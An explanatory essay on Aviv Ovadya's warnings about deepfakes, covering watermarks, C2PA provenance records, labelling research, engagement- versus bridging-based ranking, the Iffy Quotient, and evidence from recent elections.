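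Delay only works while developers are still withholding a tool. In August 2022 Stability AI let anyone download the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who has them can run the generator at home, where no company can refuse a request or keep a log, and nobody can recall the copies. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) accept that malicious content from open-source models will carry no disclosure of its origin. They treat detectors as the main defence against it, but detectors often fail once people have reposted a file.

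About three years passed between the paper and the release of Stable Diffusion. In that time companies founded the main coalition for authenticating media, but camera makers were only starting to support its standard when the model's weights came out. The delay was useful but too short. It is also a poor test of the paper's argument, because it happened because good generators were hard to build, not because of any release policy. The episode does support the futility objection in one respect, since a careful company's restraint achieves little once a competitor has published a model nearly as good. The case for delay still holds for a capability that no open model yet has.

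### Rules for toolmakers

In *Making deepfake tools doesn't have to be irresponsible. Here's how* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Ovadya addressed the people who build the tools and rejected the excuse that they can do nothing about misuse. He thought the simplest precaution was to vet customers, as the video company Synthesia did by working only with businesses it had checked. Developers could also limit what a tool makes. Humen, for instance, offered only a fixed set of movements for the person in a generated video.

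Neither precaution suits a general tool for the public, so he listed others for that case, expanding a shorter list in the paper with Whittlestone. Developers could:

- label the output visibly or audibly, and record in the file how the tool made it
- require the consent of the person whose face or voice the tool imitates
- avoid making the output unusually hard to detect, and keep the builders of detectors informed
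- hide watermarks in the output, some that anyone can read and some that are secret
- keep logs that researchers and journalists can check a suspicious file against
- write terms of use that penalise removing the labels or impersonating people without consent.

The voice-cloning company Lyrebird checked for consent by making users speak particular phrases before it would model their voice, so a scammer couldn't just upload a recording of somebody else. Keeping logs is riskier, because a searchable record of what people have made could expose them. Ovadya acknowledged that some of his measures carried risks, that none was sufficient alone, and that together they "may buy us only a little more time".

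He also saw that a company in a competitive market would struggle to justify the extra work. So he wanted funders to stop supporting tools whose developers made no attempt to prevent misuse, and app stores to require the precautions by default. Leibowicz and colleagues repeated the app-store proposal in 2021, citing Ovadya's 2020 Medium post *Making Sense of Deepfake Mitigations*. An app store is a good place to apply pressure because most people who make fakes rely on consumer apps.

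But these methods don't fit every developer. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, studied deepfake software that volunteers develop in public, and warned that measures based on research in private companies may not suit such projects well. A volunteer project has no customers to vet. The law also leaves gaps. Forensics researcher Hany Farid told Scientific American that the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, does not hold the maker of a "nudify" app accountable.

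California has moved closer to Ovadya's idea. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, starting in January 2027, the state's AI Transparency Act will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that don't mark their output. The ban could cover open models, at least on sites that obey Californian law.

### Why a deliberate mark is easier to find

A watermark reader checks a file for a known pattern, whereas a detector relies on accidental traces that suggest the file is probably synthetic. Suppose a generator hides a 40-bit pattern in every video, and the reader tolerates up to four wrong bits so that compressed copies still match. If unmarked videos give random bits, about one in 11 million will match by accident. On a platform with a million genuine videos, the reader would usually raise no false alarms, while a detector with 99 per cent accuracy would raise about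 10,000. Leibowicz and colleagues accordingly thought that platforms could respond automatically to a deliberate signature.

They said watermarks in consumer apps would catch two of their fictional characters, the teenager "Bully Bob" and "Propagandist Paul", who makes political clips for profit, because both use whatever apps they can find. Watermarks would not catch "Nation-state Nancy", who has her own researchers and can build a generator that adds no mark.

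Bob and Paul have more options now than they had in 2021. Young and colleagues note that novices can easily remove visible marks, and that websites offering to erase them from the output of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 were widespread by October 2025. Hidden marks are harder to remove, but researchers have stripped them almost perfectly with little loss of quality. California's law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this is technically feasible. Young and colleagues say it is not feasible. The detection dilemma also applies to watermarks. Young and colleagues warn against giving everyone access to a watermark reader without further safeguards, because an attacker can keep altering a file until the tool no longer detects the watermark.

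An attacker can also use accurate marks to discredit genuine media. Young and colleagues describe someone using an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a real photograph. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture, but a crude checking service then reports it as AI-generated. A guilty politician can cite that report as apparent proof that the photograph is fake. Young and colleagues propose showing viewers where the edit occurred, with a thumbnail of the original, so that they can judge whether it matters.

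### One photograph and its C2PA record

A missing watermark doesn't show that media is genuine, so genuine media needs its own evidence. In his 2018 essay, Ovadya called for authenticity infrastructure, meaning the devices, standards and software needed to record a media file's provenance (where it came from and how it was changed) and show it to users. The most developed attempt is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which launched in 2021 with Microsoft as a co-founder. Its open standard attaches signed provenance records to media, and users see them as Content Credentials.

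Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a protest with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture. It puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time and the device, and signs the manifest with a secret key. When an editor crops the picture, software that supports the standard adds the crop to the manifest, calculates a new hash and signs again. The newspaper publishes the picture with its manifest attached.

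When a reader opens the picture, a checking program looks for the manifest and confirms that the signature comes from a signer on a trusted list. It then recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they match, nobody has altered the picture since the last signature. The check doesn't show that the caption is accurate. In *Holding the Line*, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a missile fragment photographed outside a school in Israel. The photograph could be authentic even if the missile was not Iranian.

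In practice, the record often disappears before the reader sees it. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation that was among the first to adopt C2PA. The software that brought photographs into its system stripped out the records until the newsroom persuaded the supplier to fix it. The newsroom can now keep the record intact internally, but its publishing system doesn't support C2PA, so the record is gone by the time the photograph appears. Social media platforms also regularly strip such data, including those of companies on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok joined that committee in July 2026, according to C2PA.

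A watermark can help here by carrying a number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (looser hashes that still match after small changes). Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them either a valid manifest was still attached or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly. An ordinary upload can rule out both, because a platform that strips the manifest and compresses the picture also changes its hash. The watermark may then lead to the right manifest without proving that this copy is faithful to it. Newsrooms can get round this with a Sony link that lets outsiders view a picture's provenance, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*.

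The record can also be wrong from the start. Young and colleagues found that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence unless it has protected hardware for signing. On most personal computers, the owner can alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Current phones are easier to secure. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* describes a flaw in Nikon's camera software that let people combine a fake image with an authentic photograph and still get a valid signature. Nikon had to revoke its certificates.

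C2PA (2026) reported more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of its standard. But Young and colleagues, whose employer has an interest in promoting the standard, expect most files to fail their checks until more people use it. Some companies have also used it mainly to mark AI content. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) criticised Samsung because its Galaxy S25 phones attached a record only to pictures edited with AI, and not to the ordinary photographs Ovadya wanted to protect.

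### Whether labels change what people believe

Ovadya wrote that the authenticity stamps he proposed "must affect the psychology of belief formation", and that merely labelling something as forged would probably not be enough. Engineers can easily overlook this condition, but even a perfect record doesn't help readers who ignore or misunderstand it.

Eight years later, this is still the least developed part of the system. Young and colleagues left detailed study of users to later work and note that platforms display provenance in very different ways. They recommend showing the public only high-confidence results by default, because people may trust a weak result too much.

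Labels can affect belief, though not always as intended. Schellmann and colleagues report that disclosing the use of AI tends to reduce trust in news articles, and that audiences mind it less in financial or sports coverage than in politics. This puts honest publishers at a disadvantage, because forgers don't disclose their use of AI. They also suspect that adding another credential could weaken a national newspaper's trusted name but might help a less familiar local paper. This was an informed guess from a workshop with journalists, researchers and technologists, and it would need to be tested on readers.

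### People without verified cameras

The most important objection to authenticity infrastructure came from Witness, which had helped build it by releasing a footage verification app with the Guardian Project in 2013. Its *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) drew on 21 interviews to set out 14 dilemmas that would arise if such tools became normal. If audiences come to expect a tick on every genuine video, they may disbelieve people who can't provide one, including those with old phones, poor connections or modified operating systems. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* adds that C2PA cameras are so expensive that mainly professionals use them.

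The technology may endanger people who do have it. A record of where and when someone filmed a police killing helps a court, but it also helps the police find the witness. Schellmann and colleagues note that some newsrooms deliberately send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't support C2PA. Their pictures appear as unverified beside authenticated ones, so viewers may be least likely to believe the photographers who take the greatest risks.

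Witness asked that people be able to opt in or out "without prejudice", and that a provenance record be "a signal rather than *the* signal" of trust. It later took part in C2PA's assessment of harms and misuse. Some of this now appears in policy. Young and colleagues want a record to include identity only where a person or organisation deliberately adds it, and from 2028 California's law will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer provenance as an option. Even so, in 2026 Witness published another report on how C2PA records could assist surveillance, and warned of new privacy risks without proper safeguards.

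Letting people opt out protects their privacy but doesn't ensure that others will believe them. Witness's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) argues that nobody should automatically discredit content without provenance. Young and colleagues concede that audiences may do so as credentials become common. They recommend making secure recording available where internet access is unreliable, but cameras that work offline are the hardest to trust.

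## Platform incentives and Ovadya's position after 2022

A detector's verdict or a provenance record can only help people who have seen the clip, and platforms decide much of what people see. Ovadya's first warning, which did not depend on synthetic media, was about how platforms make those decisions. According to Warzel, he argued in his 2016 presentation that Facebook, Twitter and Google put clicks, shares and advertising money ahead of the quality of information.

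*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes engagement-based ranking, the usual method platforms use to order their feeds. For each post that a platform could show a user, software predicts how likely the user is to click, comment or share, combines the predictions into a single score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. The score doesn't depend on whether the post is true. People who want attention learn to produce more of what scores well, which is often sensational or hostile to the other side.

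A forged clip of a politician insulting voters therefore spreads for the same reason as a genuine clip edited to look like an insult. The forger's advantage is in producing the clip, since he doesn't have to wait for the politician to say something he can use.

Ovadya also made this argument in his 2018 essay, although it is mainly about forgery. One of its four proposals was to make information markets "reward reality". He wrote that attention and money went to misinformation and divisiveness whether the publisher was a Russian troll or an established newspaper. He suggested changing how Facebook turns popularity into prominence in the news feed, improving media literacy, and perhaps paying people who catch forgeries.

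### The Iffy Quotient

The essay's first proposal was to monitor the information ecosystem continuously, which Ovadya was already trying to do. In late 2016 he began work on a dashboard of attention to unreliable sites, which became the Iffy Quotient at the University of Michigan. *Iffy Quotient* (Resnick, Ovadya and Gilchrist, 2018) describes the calculation. Each day the monitoring company NewsWhip supplies the 5,000 links with the most engagement on Facebook, and another 5,000 for Twitter. The program looks up each link's site in the lists of Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates publishers. Sites on its "questionable" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience" lists count as iffy, sites on its other lists count as OK, and the rest are unknown. The original quotient was the iffy share of all 5,000 links.

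Unknown sites usually made up 40 to 60 per cent of the links, which lowered the quotient. If 250 links were iffy, 2,250 were OK and 2,500 were unknown, the original quotient would be 5 per cent. In 2019 the center switched to NewsGuard as its main source of ratings and dropped unrated sites from the calculation, so the same links would score 10 per cent. In 2023, Resnick and colleagues changed the main measure again, from the share of links to the share of engagement. They had warned from the beginning that the trends meant more than the absolute numbers.

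The Iffy Quotient roughly doubled on both Facebook and Twitter between January and November 2016. Facebook's began to fall in about March 2017. By September 2018 it was slightly below its early 2016 level, while Twitter's was still nearly twice as high as in early 2016. Under the 2019 method, Facebook's figure fell from 12.2 to 7.2 per cent between October 2018 and July 2019, while Twitter's went from 11.1 to 10.9, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *U-M's Iffy Quotient shows steady drop of questionable information on social media* (2019).

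The rise in 2016 fits Ovadya's warning, but it doesn't show that ranking was the cause. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that the public wanted more sensational political news before the election, and that publishers with financial or political motives probably supplied more of it. The later difference between the platforms is better evidence that company decisions matter, because both companies faced much the same news and publishers.

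The comparison is sharper for the week after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, when Twitter and Facebook both announced moderation measures, including suspensions of Donald Trump. Twitter's quotient fell from 23.5 per cent on January 5 to 8.7 per cent on January 12, while Facebook's only fell from 16.5 to 16.1, according to the Center for Social Media Responsibility. This is still not an experiment, since the two platforms had different users and took different measures. It is also weak evidence of what a change in ranking would do, because the measures were suspensions and other moderation.

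The Iffy Quotient barely measures the spread of deepfakes. It counts links to websites, so it misses a fake video that somebody uploads directly to Facebook. Media Bias/Fact Check might never rate sites such as YouTube, where users supply the content. Deepfakes could therefore become far more common without changing the Iffy Quotient. The Center for Social Media Responsibility has stopped updating it, and the data end in July 2025, so this attempt at the continuous monitoring Ovadya wanted ended before the 2026 midterm elections.

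### Statements after generative AI reached the public

In January 2024, Ovadya spoke to The Washington Post for a story about politicians who dismissed damaging recordings as AI fakes. He said that the public knew far more about deepfakes than it had five years earlier, and that politicians who saw others escape criticism this way would do the same. He called this "a contagion effect" and compared it to the spread of false claims about rigged elections.

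Ovadya said technology companies could watermark audio and join the coalition developing provenance standards. Most importantly, he said, they could stop their algorithms from promoting sensational content that might be false. As long as the incentives favoured sensationalism and conflict, platforms would surface that kind of content, "whether deepfake or not".

In this remark, Ovadya treats deepfakes as one case of an older problem, but the interview as a whole still reflects his earlier concerns. The contagion effect is the liar's dividend spreading by imitation, and he had been recommending watermarks and proof of origin since 2018 and 2019.

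The story's examples show that contagion would be hard to measure, because nobody can count false denials accurately when so many of the denials might be true. Trump's claim that a critical ad had used AI was plainly false, since the ad showed gaffes that many people had witnessed. But when a politician in Tamil Nadu called a leaked recording "machine generated", experts could not tell whether it was real. Commentators in Taiwan also said that a video was machine generated after it appeared to show a politician entering a hotel with a woman, and that case was unresolved too.

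Ovadya's other work in this period was mostly about AI systems in general. Futurism reported that OpenAI had asked him to test GPT-4 before its release as part of a red team, a group that looks for ways a system can fail or cause harm. He told Marketplace in March 2023 that such testing needed to go further. In an article for Wired that year, he proposed "violet teaming", in which people who discover how a model could damage an institution also use the model to help defend that institution. For example, testers who found that a model could flood a regulator with fake letters from constituents might use the same model to build a tool that helps the regulator cope.

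He also proposed "contextualization engines", tools that would give people the background to a claim or clip when they come across it. These could help with misleading genuine videos as well as fakes, because they would not depend on finding traces of AI. He was interested in this before generative AI became widely available, and his 2020 speaker biography at MIT Technology Review listed contextualization and recommendation engines among his subjects, alongside deepfakes.

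*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest later discussion of deepfakes that Ovadya co-wrote. He was one of 23 authors, so the paper is weak evidence of what he would have written alone. They listed deepfake videos aimed at elections in seven countries, including one released on election day in Taiwan showing a former rival endorsing a candidate. They found "scant evidence" that such videos had materially affected any result. But they warned that realistic fakes could deprive the news media of an "epistemic backstop", the authority that recordings used to have in settling what happened. They also thought watermarks might deter only relatively unsophisticated attackers.

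### Bridging-based ranking

By the time of the Washington Post interview, Ovadya (2022) had already argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that platforms' algorithms should favour content that wins approval across social divides. He preferred this to engagement-based ranking, which he considered divisive, and to chronological feeds, which reward whoever posts most.

Suppose a platform has two political groups of 100 people each. A simple engagement ranking could order posts by total likes, while a simple bridging ranking could order them by the number of likes from whichever group likes the post less.

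| Post | Likes from group A | Likes from group B | Engagement score | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged clip of group B's candidate taking a bribe | 80 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| Genuine clip of group B's candidate taking a bribe | 80 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| Guide to a new voting procedure | 40 | 35 | 75 | 35 |
| Invented story about a heroic dog | 60 | 55 | 115 | 55 |

Engagement-based ranking puts both bribery clips, one genuine and one forged, above the voting guide, while bridging-based ranking puts them below it. With bridging-based ranking, the forged clip loses its audience without anyone having to decide whether it is fake, which is an advantage when detectors are unreliable. However, this method ranks the genuine clip just as low, and the invented dog story comes first under both methods because people on both sides can like something false.

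The last result is awkward for Ovadya, who wanted citizens to be able to hold officials to account, because an official's supporters often don't welcome evidence of misconduct. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data on 70 million links shared on Facebook. A naive form of bridging could raise the quality of the sites among the top-ranked links but also push down links about controversial topics. They suggested that platforms may need to apply bridging within topics, so that posts about abortion, for example, compete with each other and not with recipes.

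Ovadya and Thorburn might reply that counting likes is only a crude stand-in for what they want. They define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, and say it aims to make conflict more constructive without removing it. X already uses a form of bridging in Community Notes, where a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This avoids part of the problem because it ranks the notes and leaves the post in place.

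Platforms also have a financial reason to hesitate, because optimising more for bridging means optimising less for engagement. Ovadya and Thorburn treat how much the two goals conflict as an open question. In an article for Nieman Lab, they argued that less toxic feeds would probably reduce the need for moderation, which is expensive.

In 2022 Ovadya proposed "platform democracy", in which the people affected, rather than the companies, would decide what a feed should reward. One model is the citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public deliberates with the help of impartial facilitators, as happened in Ireland on abortion and in France on climate policy. He has since extended the idea to AI. According to his DemocracyNext profile, his main aim is to ensure that the governance of AI keeps up with its advances, using lessons from deliberative democracy. He also founded the AI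 & Democracy Foundation.

This was a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, since Ovadya had criticised engagement incentives before he wrote about deepfakes and returned to them afterwards. *Bridging-Based Ranking* appeared in May 2022, three months before Stable Diffusion and six months before ChatGPT, so he was giving ranking more attention before either was released. His idea of the catastrophe shifted in the same direction. In 2018 he feared a failure of the marketplace of ideas, and in 2022 he warned of a "division threshold" beyond which democracy could no longer function.

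Few of his statements after 2022 deal specifically with deepfakes, and the 2024 paper appears to be the latest. That doesn't show that he now thinks deepfakes matter less, since he may have thought that other people were working on them.

### The election record and the charge of alarmism

Ovadya expected people to call him an alarmist. "Alarmism can be good", he told Warzel in January 2018, while describing a future in which forgery became easy and things kept getting worse. He was right that the tools would become cheap and easy to use, and that politicians would learn to dismiss recordings as fake. His prediction of an infocalypse is harder to check because he never said how anyone would recognise one. Warzel described Ovadya's projection as covering two decades, although Ovadya's essay that year suggested people might "soon find out".

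The elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, were the first large test after generative AI became widely available. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that people had overestimated the danger, that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI, and that attention to AI distracts from older threats such as voter disenfranchisement.

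The paper's main reason is that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only tiny effects on turnout. Someone who can make a thousand fake videos cheaply still has to get people to watch them and change their minds.

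This is a strong argument against the fear that deepfakes will decide elections, and Summerfield and colleagues, including Ovadya, nearly conceded the point. It is weaker against Ovadya's other fear, that people will stop accepting real evidence. *Don't Panic Yet* itself cites an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. That result is reassuring about deception, but Ovadya was also worried about excessive doubt. Voters can also become less able to agree on what the candidates did without the election's winner changing.

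But this reply makes Ovadya's position harder to test. If an election unaffected by deepfakes doesn't count against the warning, the warning has to be tested another way, such as by whether the public becomes less willing to accept genuine recordings and stays that way. The excessive scepticism in those studies could also have existed long before synthetic media.

It is also hard to isolate a fake's effect on a single election. Before Kentucky's Republican primary in May 2026, a pro-Trump group used an AI-generated video to suggest that congressman Thomas Massie was in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen, according to Salon (2026). Massie said its makers hoped older voters wouldn't realise it was an "AI generated lie". He lost, but Trump had also endorsed his opponent, and nobody can tell from the result how many votes the video changed, if any.

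Paid ads also expose a gap in Ovadya's preferred remedy, bridging-based ranking, which reduces the free attention a divisive post receives but not the attention an advertiser buys. Unless platforms applied similar rules to advertising, a campaign with enough money could still show voters a deepfake, and changes to social media feeds would not affect its television ads.
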